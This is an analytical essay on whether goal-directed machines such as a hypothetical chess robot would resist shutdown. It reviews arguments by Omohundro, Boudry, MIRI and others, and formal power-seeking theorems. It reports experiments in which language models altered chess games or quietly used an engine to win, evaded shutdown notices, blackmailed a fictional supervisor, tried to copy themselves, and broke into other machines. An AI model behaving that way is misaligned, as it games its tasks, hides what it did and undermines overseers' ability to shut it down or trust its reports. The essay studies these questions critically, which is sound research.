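The rule that scores an interrupted game at the robot's current chance of winning has a more general version. In *Stopping Superintelligence*, a talk responding to Omohundro, Tyler considered machines that are supposed to switch themselves off. Omohundro had described an objection, which he credited to Carl Shulman, that even a small doubt about whether to shut down could be decisive for such a machine, because a mistaken shutdown would lose so much. For the robot with 900 later wins at stake, a 1% chance that shutting down is a mistake means an expected loss of 9 wins, ten times what it would lose by locking the door.

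Tyler replied that the designers choose the utility of being off and can keep it equal at all times to the expected utility of staying on. In the 100-day example, the robot would then receive a utility of 900 if it were shut down. Leaving the door alone gives an expected utility of 9 + 450 + 450 = 909, and locking it gives 908.1, so the robot leaves the door alone.

Tyler's method works in theory, but the utility of being off has to equal the utility of staying on. If the designers set the utility of being off at 1,000 when staying on is worth 900, the robot does best by switching itself off. When the two are equal, the robot has no reason to resist being switched off, but it also has no reason to maintain the switch. Fixing a loose wire, for example, would take time away from chess and gain nothing.

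### Goals that apply only while the machine is running

The philosopher Maarten Boudry argued in an essay for the website Human Progress that a chess program's goal is confined to one game or even one move. He wrote that no engine resists being switched off just before it delivers mate, although "you can't checkmate if you're unplugged". In his view, people worry about machines protecting themselves because they assume a machine's goals will be as persistent as an animal's. They assume this, he argued, because until recently everything they knew that pursued goals was a product of natural selection, in which survival is a precondition for everything else.

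Boudry is right that chess engines don't resist being switched off, even just before mate, but the one-game horizon doesn't explain why. Just before mate, the probability of winning if play continues, p, is 1. For a robot that counts only the current game and treats an interruption as a failure to win, the value of staying on, V, is therefore also 1, the maximum. If the horizon were the only difference between the robot and the engine, we should expect the engine to resist most at this point. It doesn't resist because no legal move affects the off switch, no position includes the switch, and an unfinished game has no score.

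Boudry recommends that designers make every goal conditional and limited in time, so that the machine pursues it only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. Pursuing a goal only while running does not remove the incentive to prevent shutdown. Omohundro's robot also wins games only while it is running, which is why it guards the plug. To remove the incentive, the objective has to rank actions as if the machine were going to keep running. The condition about instructions would do more, but it describes how the machine should behave without specifying how to score outcomes to produce that behavior.

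He also suggests an explicit clause that sets the machine's reward to zero if it resists shutdown in any way. In the 100-day example, a robot that leaves the door alone expects 459 wins. If the clause catches a locked door with probability d, a robot that locks it expects (1 − d) × 908.1 wins. Locking the door is therefore the worse choice if the clause catches slightly more than 49% of such attempts. That standard is not demanding for locked doors, but the robot might find a form of resistance that the clause catches less often, as in Omohundro's story of the robot that was not allowed near cash machines.

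Despite these objections, Boudry is right on the broader point that having a goal doesn't inevitably lead to self-protection. An intelligent machine doesn't have to be given an objective that covers all its future games. He allows one exception, for machines that copy themselves and compete without human supervision, because selection would favour those that are hard to switch off. But his explanation from biology doesn't refute the 2008 argument, which never relied on a survival instinct.

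### Deadlines and helpers

"The Basic AI Drives" considers utility functions with built-in time limits. Omohundro warned that unless designers set these limits very carefully, the machine would be motivated to create proxy systems or hire outside agents that lack the limits.

Whether a robot with a time limit has a reason to copy itself depends on what the limit applies to. Suppose the robot has to stop at midnight, and building a copy takes as long as playing two games, of which it would win 1.8 on average. If its objective counts the copy's wins over the next 100 days, the copy adds about 900 expected wins. The designers have limited how long the robot runs but not which wins its objective counts, so it has a strong reason to build the copy.

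If the objective counts only wins before midnight, whoever achieves them, the robot gains nothing by building a successor to play after midnight. But a copy built first thing in the morning can still play eight games that day, which adds 7.2 wins for the loss of 1.8, so the robot still builds it. At midnight, nothing in the robot's objective favours switching the copy off. If the copy has the same deadline, it has no reason to continue. A simpler program that the robot wrote to play chess for it might have no deadline, in which case it would keep playing.

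Tyler described a similar scene, in which people tell a machine to turn itself off and then face an army of its helpers, all still trying to finish the job. He saw a dilemma. A machine whose preferences extend past its switch-off date may set up helpers to pursue them after that date, while one whose preferences end there can leave problems for later, such as pollution that does no damage until after the date. The chess robot might run its motors so hot that they burn out at midnight if this gained it a tenth of a win today. It would not do so if its objective covered another 100 days.

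Tyler proposed a quiet period before each shutdown, in which the machine's utility depends on not doing what it did before. It would then have a reason to call off its helpers. He also proposed that the machine treat any machines it builds as parts of itself, which must also be switched off. He thought these steps would make the problem fairly manageable, though he expected people to be reluctant to switch off a very useful machine at regular intervals.

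*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2020 paper, describes a theoretical design that combines a short horizon with a physical barrier. The program runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes its reward for one episode at a time. The episode ends when the operator leaves, so any effects the program has on the outside world come too late to change that episode's reward. In the limit, the program has no incentive to gain power in the outside world. The design needs both the horizon and the barrier, because a short episode would achieve little if the program could reach the outside world and benefit before the episode ended. Events inside the room during an episode can still affect the reward, just as the owner's approach in mid-game affected the chess robot's reward.

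### Four machines that play the same chess

So far, the robot's objective has included a value for an interruption because one was given in the example. A chess engine's objective has no such value, and one can't be inferred from a record of its games.

Imagine four machines that could all block their off switch at very little cost. They differ only in their objectives.

| Objective | Blocks the switch in mid-game? | Looks for more games? |
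|---|---|---|
| Win as many games as possible | Yes | Yes |
| Win this game; an unfinished game counts as a loss | Yes | No |
| Win this game; unfinished games don't count | No | No |
| Win this game; an unfinished game counts as a win | No, it presses the switch itself | No |

If nobody ever interrupts a game and every game takes the same time, all four machines play identical chess, so we could not identify which one we had even from a million finished games.

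*Chess bots do not have goals* mainly argues that many utility functions look like "trying to win" when the only options are legal moves, but only a small subset of them still look like it in the real world. According to the post, training has no mechanism for picking out this subset. A network trained on chess positions gets no benefit from modeling anything else, so any capacity it used for the rest of the world would be wasted. One reader added that AlphaGo had an estimated 8.2 million parameters (the values that training adjusts), which may not leave much room for anything but Go.

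The post also says that an engine trying to win in the ordinary sense would bait weaker opponents into mistakes, object to illegal moves and look for more games. These examples are good evidence that "trying to win" poorly describes an engine away from the board. The post also cites the lack of any reward for winning after training as evidence against a chess bot having a goal. This evidence is weaker, because the chess robot in the basic AI drives argument doesn't need a reward either and only needs to predict its wins.

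The number of utility functions that fit the data also doesn't determine which one a machine will have. Omohundro assumed that designers would write the robot's objective in terms of what they want to happen in the world. If they do, they can choose the first row of the table directly. The post's argument works best against a different inference, that a machine that pursues checkmate relentlessly would pursue winning relentlessly anywhere.

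### Stockfish as a machine that steers

The post was a reply to MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay that uses Stockfish to illustrate goal-oriented behaviour. MIRI calls a system goal-oriented if it "persistently modifies the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome", whether or not it has feelings. In MIRI's view, Stockfish meets this definition because it always plays to win, changes its plans whenever the opponent interferes, and prepares for obstacles many moves ahead.

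The essay then argues that long tasks in an unpredictable world require the same qualities, because a machine has to overcome obstacles and keep pursuing its goal. If the goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person who blocks the path is an obstacle, just as a wall is. So is a person who wants to switch the machine off or give it a new goal. On this view, designers can't keep the machine's ability to overcome the obstacles they want it to overcome while removing its ability to overcome people, because the same machinery does both.

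MIRI points out that customers want machines to finish long projects and that companies are trying to build such machines. This is a serious reply to Boudry, who thinks designers should simply give machines short, conditional goals. A machine that works on a project for a month needs an objective that covers the month, or something that has the same effect.

But the essay moves quickly from obstacles within a chess game to obstacles in general. MIRI writes that nothing the other player does will make Stockfish go easy on them. This is true of chess moves, but a player who is also the user can make Stockfish play worse by changing its settings. The essay also states that a machine needs no survival instinct to treat shutdown as a threat, so long as it is "highly capable and goal-oriented at all". Stockfish is a counterexample if being the best chess player in the world counts as highly capable,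 because it doesn't treat shutdown as a threat.

MIRI clearly has broader capabilities in mind, and its essay says that goal-oriented behaviour alone doesn't make Stockfish a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people at everything. A MIRI employee who replied to the post *Chess bots do not have goals* had never heard anyone claim that enough optimization would make a chess bot dangerous. The employee explained that the essay used chess to answer people who say that AI will never beat humans at mental work, or never pursue a goal over a long series of steps. Chess engines are counterexamples to both claims. The essay did not use them to show what a machine would do about its off switch.

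Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, took the same approach in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page of the book's online supplement, compares intelligence to an engine in the mechanical sense. A rocket motor and a hamster in a wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn another form of energy into motion. Similarly, intelligence is whatever predicts the world and steers it towards an outcome. Stockfish steers chessboards towards checkmate whatever its opponent tries, "short of turning Stockfish off".

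That exception amounts to conceding most of what the post's author wanted. The supplement also has an argument that fits the four machines rather well. Good predictors tend to agree because they are all predicting the same world, but good steerers can choose different destinations, however skilled they are. If so, we can't infer anything from Stockfish's skill on the board about where a more general machine built from it would steer.

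### Fighting for every pawn

Yudkowsky wrote that Stockfish fights for every pawn by default. One could imagine a program that plays equally well and lets a beaten opponent have a pawn or two, he said, but it would not be simpler to build. He meant this as an analogy for a superintelligence that takes all of the Sun's energy and leaves none for humanity.

Readers disagreed about how much this proves. One pointed out that a player who only wants to capture three pawns can easily do so against Stockfish, but will lose the game. Another, defending Yudkowsky, described a program that gives away a pawn when its score is above +20 and would stay above +15 without the pawn. The reader said this would work but would require an extra rule.

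Scores of +15 and +20 are both as good as certain wins, so the pawn makes practically no difference. Stockfish still defends it because its search picks the higher score, however small the benefit, and nothing in its scoring counts against defending the pawn. The chess robot would treat its switch the same way. If nothing in the robot's objective counts against blocking the switch, c is zero and any positive value of q × V is enough to make the robot block it. Shrinking V with a shorter horizon is therefore not a reliable safeguard on its own.

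However, the argument from simplicity also explains why Stockfish ignores the off switch. The simplest version of Stockfish fights for every pawn, but programmers would have to write a great deal of extra code to make it take the switch into account. A machine whose plans already covered the room, the switch and the owner would instead need an extra rule to leave the switch alone. Yudkowsky's point therefore applies to anything that is already part of a machine's search, which for Stockfish includes pawns but not the off switch.

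### Disputes about words and disputes about behaviour

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow objected to the way the book talks about AI wanting things. In his October 2025 blog post *Computers Don't Want*, he summarized its third chapter as arguing that AI has no desires of its own but that we can reason about it as though it did. He thought the later chapters treated the desires as real. Fortnow wrote that a computer follows simple instructions, and that although these can produce behaviour too complex for anyone to understand, the complexity isn't evidence of desires. He was more worried about people who misuse AI or trust it too much.

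Commenters asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation, and one suggested that following instructions at a low level can amount to agency at a higher one. The chess robot supports the commenters, at least in its behaviour. It locks the door because its program compares 459 with 908.1 and takes the larger number, and it does so whether people describe this as following instructions or as wanting to win. Fortnow's objection matters more as a warning about method, because once people have said that a machine "wants" something, they can easily predict its behaviour in situations where nobody has checked whether the description fits.

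One online critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's approach points out that a chess engine does nothing if somebody flips over the board, swaps the pieces or refuses to make its moves for it. If the engine nevertheless wants to win, the critic argues, then knowing that a machine wants something helps us very little in predicting what it will do in the real world. If the engine doesn't want to win, then a machine can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

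The dispute over Stockfish is about the meaning of "goal". MIRI, Fortnow, Boudry and the critic all expect it to find the mate and to do nothing about the flipped board or the switch. In the discussion of *Chess bots do not have goals*, its author offered two definitions. By the looser one, a system has a goal if it moves towards some outcome more than away from it, so Stockfish has one. The stricter one requires a simple description of the goal to predict what the system does in general, and "trying to win" does not predict what Stockfish does beyond the board.

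The two sides expect different things of more general machines. MIRI holds that getting better at long tasks and becoming harder to divert are nearly the same development, and cites OpenAI's 2024 model o1 as both a better planner and more tenacious than its predecessors. If that is right, machines that can finish longer projects should also circumvent people more often, unless somebody finds a way to prevent it. According to the post, useful work doesn't require robust goals, which implies that a machine could become much better at long projects and still stop when somebody tells it to.

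They also disagree about what training on chess would do to a machine that already knows a lot about the world. One reader asked the critic to imagine a model trained on all the data humanity has, then put through extreme training never to lose at chess. The model could choose to say anything to anyone, so the reader expected it to find ways to avoid losing that have nothing to do with good moves. The critic expected a general-purpose model that was also very good at chess, unless the training deliberately rewarded things like threatening opponents.

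A third participant observed that the easiest way to avoid losing is not to play. If a robot counts only losses, at −1 each, and will lose 100 of its next 1,000 games, V is −100, so it would score higher if it were switched off.

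## What happened when language models were given a chess game and a computer

Early in 2025, researchers gave language models access to a computer and asked them to win a chess game on it. This is probably the closest anyone has come to building Omohundro's chess-playing robot.

The researchers worked at Palisade Research, a Californian organisation that studies how people might lose control of AI systems. They called their paper "Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models". *Specification gaming* means meeting the wording of a task in a way its author didn't intend. A *reasoning model* is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers.

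The task was to beat Stockfish, which none of the models had a realistic chance of doing by playing chess. Morris (2025) reported in *Sore loser* that the models always played Black and could type commands on a computer. They also had a scratchpad, a text box where they could work things out before each move, and the researchers could read it.

Palisade tested seven models and ran hundreds of games with each, according to TIME, which reported the first results in February 2025. In 37% of its games, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to alter the game instead of playing it. It succeeded in 6% of its games, or about one attempt in six. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% of its games and never succeeded. The other five models didn't try unless the researchers gave them hints. In one game it was losing, o1-preview wrote in its scratchpad that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game",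 and then altered the game.

In later figures from the study, o3, a newer OpenAI model, tried to alter 74% of its games, and R1's rate is now 8%. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, who are critical of this kind of research, give both figures in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025).

All these rates are approximate. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told TIME that companies change their models without telling users, so the same test could give a different result a month later. The researchers left out preliminary games in which o1-preview had a higher rate. That rate then dropped, possibly because OpenAI had tightened the model's restrictions. R1's rate is probably too low, because heavy demand on its servers gave it less time to reason.

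### What the prompt changed

The wording of the task greatly affected how often the models altered the game. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never did so at first. When the prompt described Stockfish as "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion", they altered it more than two-thirds of the time, according to *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, Klein's article for Chess.com.

The chess robot would respond to this information too, so the models' response does not necessarily mean that the researchers gave them the idea. Suppose the robot's objective covers only the current game, and altering the game works one time in six. A robot with an even chance of winning by ordinary play should then play on. If it learns that its opponent is practically unbeatable, it should alter the game, even though nobody has suggested doing so.

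Researchers could separate the two explanations by using the same wording with an opponent the model could see was weak. A hint in the wording should still work, whereas a model that calculated as the robot does would have more reason to play chess. Klein reports that the researchers hoped to try other engines.

The robot is a worse match for o1-preview's overall rate. A machine that maximized its chance of beating Stockfish would have tried to alter every game, but o1-preview left 63% of them alone. The percentages don't show whether it considered altering those games and decided against it, or never considered it. The second explanation would fit Carlsmith's point that a system can understand a plan's benefits without including the plan in its search.

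### Two players at the same board

| | Stockfish | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chess strength | Better than any human | Almost no chance against Stockfish |
| Action set | Legal moves | Any command it can type, including moves |
| World model | Chess positions | What it learned from text, plus whatever it reads on the computer |
| Source of the goal | Scoring that people programmed and trained | A sentence in the prompt, combined with the effects of training |
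| Horizon | The current search | The task, here one game |

Chess strength clearly isn't what produces actions beyond the board, since the much weaker player took them.

When the researchers asked language models how they would win against a chess engine, several proposed interfering with the game or getting help from another engine. According to Klein, the researchers were surprised that the models could predict this behaviour.

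However, the players differ in every row of the table, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each difference contributed. A better experiment would test the same language model without the commands, or with the commands but different information about the computer.

The agents' time horizon is more informative, because some of them took actions other than chess moves even though they had only one game to win. This fits the earlier calculation that the robot, in mid-game, had reason to block its off switch, although its objective covered no later games.

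Altering the game is closer to Omohundro's example of the robot that increases its win register without playing than to any of the drives on his list. Palisade asked the models to win, but presumably wanted them to do it by playing chess.

### Was it cheating?

Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, called it "anthropomorphizing wildly" to give a model a task and then accuse it of cheating when it used the moves available. In *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, López found this objection more credible than Palisade's interpretation, and added that the result would be a real alignment problem if the models had broken an explicit instruction to follow the rules.

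That is a fair objection to the headlines, but it weakens the comparison with the chess robot much less, because the robot isn't malicious either and just takes the best option available. Bergstrom's description of what the models did is quite close to Omohundro's argument.

A critic in an online discussion went further, arguing that the models could reasonably have inferred that the task was a puzzle and that altering the game was the intended solution. They had unusually complete access to the computer, an invitation to look around, and an instruction to win against an opponent they couldn't beat. If they did infer this, they were doing what they thought the user wanted.

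A defender of the study replied that the differences between models were hard to explain this way, because the models probably had similar ideas of what the user intended but some were more inclined to do whatever would count as success. The results for o1 slightly support this reply. It was more powerful than o1-preview but made no attempts, so the behaviour doesn't simply increase with ability, although TIME noted that OpenAI might have patched it.

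Summerfield and colleagues objected more specifically to what Palisade counted as a hack. The definition included unexpected moves, because an agent making one intentionally might be trying to confuse the engine. But a model that plays chess badly will make many unexpected moves anyway. The critics still accepted the claim about o3, because the 74% figure refers to attempts to alter the state of the game.

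*Lessons from a Chimp* also compares research on scheming by AI with the ape-language studies of the 1970s. Researchers in that field reported impressive exchanges with chimpanzees, until Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. The paper warns against relying on striking anecdotes in the same way. The line about winning fairly, for example, is what o1-preview wrote in one game, and researchers disagree about how well such text reflects the computation that produces a model's choice.

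### Repeats with newer models

In 2026 a group called Goodhart Labs built another version of the test. The agent played White against Stockfish, and the prompt stated that the test measured the agent's own chess ability and that only a win would score. The computer had a chess engine, and the instructions didn't forbid using it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the engine in 18 of 20 games, according to echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*.

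Using the engine is milder than altering the game, but closer to Omohundro's prediction about acquiring computing power. Without being told to, Astra used extra computing power to play better, though it found the engine already running and took nothing from anyone else.

Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated the test in November. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final reports. Hoang then wondered whether a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its own ability. He added a definition saying that a test of the model's own ability asks it to rely on its own knowledge and reasoning. In all five new games, Astra read the definition, didn't use the engine and lost.

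Only five games included the definition, but they were also the only five without the engine. If the definition had made no difference, the chance of this exact match would be 1 in 53,130.

The evidence that a second kind of prompt has an effect is weaker. The consultant behind the website echohive ran the Goodhart Labs task in September with different software around the model. Astra used the engine in 3 of 10 games. In another 10 games, the prompt began with a 95-word agreement that asked for honesty and integrity and didn't mention engines. Astra never used the engine in these games and lost them all. Even if the agreement had no effect, three uses of the engine across 20 games would all fall in the 10 games without the agreement about one time in ten.

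A chess robot that only maximized wins would ignore a definition of "ability", because it changes neither the position on the board nor the strength of the engine. Astra instead went from winning all, or nearly all, of 20 games to losing five out of five. The simplest explanation is that much of the agent's objective comes from the prompt, so adding a paragraph can change the objective from "win" to "win by your own reasoning". Omohundro's robot has its goal before anyone talks to it, and would resist the change.

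It is unclear how far test results carry over to other settings. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task unrelated to chess that offered a tempting shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely changed the rate for the previous model, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. A low rate of shortcuts in a chess test could therefore mean that a newer model had recognized the test.

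### Working on after notice of shutdown

Palisade's chess games didn't involve an off switch. In a separate experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade gave 13 models a list of maths problems to request one at a time. Partway through, the researchers told the models that their next request would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

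*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when it was told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

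Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, re-tested an earlier version of the experiment in 2025. They began with Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each condition 1,000 times.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| The next request will shut you down | 7% |
| The same, with an earlier instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown has priority over the task | 100% |
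| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

The 7% in the first row is the share of runs in which Gemini complied immediately. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted everything else as a failure, including an attempt to hand in its answers early, so Gemini didn't necessarily fight the shutdown in the other 93%. Palisade counted only successful resistance, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable.

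The clearest instructions also worked on o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini. Neither tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

It is unclear which part of the new wording made the difference. Thorstad points out that it included directions on how to comply as well as what to do. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified instructions in their own version of the experiment and found them less effective than their own. The re-test also didn't include Grok 4, the model that had been hardest to stop.

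### A subgoal, or confusion about priorities?

One reading is that the models resisted because a shutdown would have kept them from finishing their maths problems. This is Omohundro's derivation with maths in place of chess. It explains why Gemini always complied when the shutdown came after the task. By then the value of staying on, V, is zero, as it is for a robot that has finished the only game its objective covers.

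Rajamanoharan and Nanda favour the other reading, that the models had two conflicting instructions and no clear way to tell which took priority. Gemini's written reasoning fits this. When it was told to allow shutdown but didn't comply at once, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task or avoid losing its progress. In some runs it also suggested that the shutdown notice might be a trick, or that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle.

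The two readings are compatible. Suppose a model aims to do what the user most wants and assigns a probability p to the user caring more about the maths than the shutdown. If it resists, it has a 0.9 chance of finishing the maths, so resisting satisfies the user with probability 0.9p. Complying satisfies the user with probability 1 − p. At p = 0.6, resisting is better, by 0.54 to 0.40. If a clearer instruction lowers p to 0.4, complying is better, by 0.60 to 0.36. In this example the model resists because staying on helps with the task, and only when its estimate of the user's priorities is wrong.

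The results fit less well with the idea that the models value survival for its own sake. A model that did should have resisted being shut down after the task, and resisted more when told that a newer model would replace it, but neither happened. Boudry's claim that language models are indifferent to shutdown may therefore be right in the sense that they don't value survival in itself, even though some of them acted to prevent a shutdown.

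In the discussion of the re-test, one reader objected that people who worried about instrumental convergence had predicted this kind of subgoal, one derived from the task. The reader said clear instructions might outweigh it in this case, but nobody could write an instruction against every harmful subgoal in advance. One of the researchers replied that a subgoal tied to a single task is very different from a tendency to self-preservation that carries over to other tasks. The reader answered that a machine could work out the same subgoal again each time.

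Omohundro's argument needs only the narrower kind, since the robot guards its plug so that it can keep playing chess. But he expected designers to find this subgoal much harder to counteract than it was in these experiments, where one sentence was usually enough.

Summerfield and colleagues, writing about an early report of the shutdown results, suggested a control with a harmless cover story. If researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better, it may waver between the two, and nobody would call this a threat to humanity. The control would be worth running, and it might show that models handle all conflicting instructions this way. Even so, an agent that had settled on doing the task would be no easier to switch off.

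Thorstad argues more broadly that the case for dangerous shutdown resistance needs more evidence. He adds that the experiment covered one task and that nobody would have been seriously harmed. He also attributes the problem largely to Grok 4 and thinks the other 12 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That seems right when models are explicitly told to comply, but without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

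### Blackmail, copies and other machines

Some other experiments resemble Omohundro's predictions more closely, but their set-ups did more to prompt the behaviour. The textbook version of the chess machine blackmails its opponent, and in a test by Anthropic, Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor. As Thorstad describes, the model could infer from emails that the supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues note that the researchers had closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure, as the researchers acknowledged. The test shows that the model could produce this behaviour, but gives little evidence of how often it would do so elsewhere.

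Omohundro also predicted that the robot would copy itself. In December 2024, researchers found that an OpenAI model facing deactivation tried to copy itself to a new server and failed, according to TIME. Summerfield and colleagues point out that researchers in experiments of this type told the model to achieve its goal at all costs and that "Nothing else matters". These instructions make the experiments a poor test of whether the behaviour appears by default, but a better match for the chess robot, whose utility function values only chess.

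OpenAI's agents did break into other machines in July 2026, when they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. But the evaluator METR thought their main motive was to learn how their evaluation was scored, according to its August report, summarized by Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

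## Whether the three ingredients together are enough

A chess robot with the three ingredients that Stockfish lacks can lock the door, predicts how the lock will affect its chance of staying on, and has an objective that counts all 1,000 games it could still play. In the earlier calculation this robot locked the door, but that calculation also assumed that the robot always takes the action with the most expected wins and values only winning. Several researchers have asked how machines with these ingredients would behave in general, without specifying a goal, and their answers differ.

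### Useful is not the same as pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence into two claims. *Goal Realization* is the claim that some things, such as having resources or staying switched on, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization, and Thorstad thinks the inference needs its own argument.

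Stockfish is a clear case of Goal Realization without Goal Pursuit. It would play better with more processor threads, but the user controls that setting. This doesn't refute Omohundro's argument, because Stockfish can neither choose the setting nor predict its effect. But it does show that a program won't seek a resource just because the resource would be useful.

Even a machine that can choose and predict may pass up something useful. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. He also imagines a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Acquiring resources first would delay the milk. Similarly, a chess robot whose goal covers only the current game has little use for a second processor if it can deliver mate on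 the next move. The rule q × V > c allows for this, because whether the robot acts to stay on depends on q and c as well as on V, which measures how useful staying on is.

Thorstad mainly argues against a much stronger claim, that machines would pursue power far enough to take control from humanity permanently. Locking a door is a far smaller step, so some of his objections don't affect the argument about the robot's off switch.

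### Regions the robot does not care about

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to express Omohundro's argument mathematically. Their model divides the world into separate regions. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region, drawing on a pool of resources that it can spend in any of them. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to each region's final state, and it picks the strategy with the highest total.

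This example has two regions, the chess room and the office next door. The robot's objective counts wins in the chess room and gives the same value to every state of the office. The robot expects to win 900 of its remaining 1,000 games with its own processor alone, and 920 if it also uses the office's computers.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that in such a case every optimal strategy takes resources from the office. Their theorem has two main conditions. Taking the resources must yield at least as much as it uses, as a solar panel eventually returns the energy that went into making it. The resources must also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them. The proof is that any strategy that takes nothing from the office yields at most 900 wins, while at least one that takes resources yields 920.

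The theorem also covers a robot that cares about the office a little. If the difference between the best and worst possible states of the office is worth 15 wins to the robot, it still takes the computers, because it gains 20 wins by taking them. If the difference is worth 25 wins, the theorem no longer applies, and the robot may leave the computers alone.

An agent that cares about a region may still change it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits and the agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn any bit to gain a unit of energy, and use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the chess room has four 0s, each standing for a game not yet won, and the office has four bits that the robot doesn't count. If the robot uses only the chess room, it has to burn two bits to convert the other two, and it ends with two wins. If it burns the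 four office bits instead, it ends with four. If it also values 1s in the office, it burns some of the office bits and sets nearly all the rest to 1. Similarly, a robot that valued chess wins in the office would turn the office into a second chess room.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The agent must be able to act in the office, and because it always finds the best strategy, it must know how every region responds to every action. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this makes the agent more or less omniscient, and that we may learn little from the model about what a limited program would find. The assumption about knowledge hardly matters for the locked door, because the robot needs to know only three facts. It matters more for a plan to take over an office full of computers without anyone stopping it.

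The model also treats the agent as separate from the world, so nothing in the world can switch it off. A modeller can add a rule that the agent loses all its useful actions when some region enters a certain state, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a crude way to represent death. Their theorem therefore supports Omohundro's prediction about resources better than his prediction about the off switch.

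### What "most goals" counts

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, dealt with shutdown more directly. They modeled a world with a finite set of states, which an agent moves between by acting. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and an *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. They proved that for most reward functions, optimal policies keep options open. An agent that maximizes its average reward over the long run also tends to avoid states it could never leave, and being off is usually such a state.

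To see what "most" means, suppose the robot will end up in one of three states: playing chess, playing checkers or off. It can stay in any of them and can switch between the two games, but it can't leave the off state. There are six ways to assign daily rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these states.

| Chess | Checkers | Off | Where an optimal robot ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Chess |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Chess |
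| 2 | 3 | 1 | Checkers |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Checkers |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Off |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Off |

The robot avoids shutdown in four of the six rows. Turner and colleagues use "most" to refer to a count of this kind. They take any reward function, reassign its numbers to the states in every possible way, and compare how many assignments favour each option. With 1,000 states to settle in, including shutdown, and a different reward for each, 999 in every 1,000 assignments would favour avoiding shutdown.

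Their definition of power also averages over goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot that is off receives 0.5 on average. A robot that can still pick the best of the three states receives 0.75, so it has more power.

We can learn very little from the table about a robot whose goal we know. If the designers chose the first row, the robot stays on, and the other five rows are irrelevant. If they chose the last row, it switches itself off, even though it stays on in most of the rows. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the assignments aren't equally likely in practice. They also caution that their theorems cover optimal policies, and real systems rarely learn optimal policies.

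Thorstad objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on reshuffled versions of them. The number of reshuffled versions that favour an outcome might still matter if it measured how easily the designers could have given the agent different values, but he doubts that it does. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. Adding more crimes to the list increases the number of reshuffled values that favour crime, but it doesn't make the helper much more likely to commit one.

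The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose we replace the off state with a standby mode that the robot can never leave, in which it can only switch between eight patterns of lights. There are now ten states, and the highest reward falls on a standby pattern in 80% of the assignments. By Turner and colleagues' method of counting, permanent standby is now the best outcome for most goals, although the robot can do nothing useful there. Thorstad's version of this example is a network of states called Dreamland, where a machine might count sheep. If the count is a good guide to behaviour, designers can make machines harmless by adding a Dreamland. But if the count fails here because a sensible machine would treat all the patterns of lights as much the same, it is also a poor guide to whether a machine would avoid shutdown.

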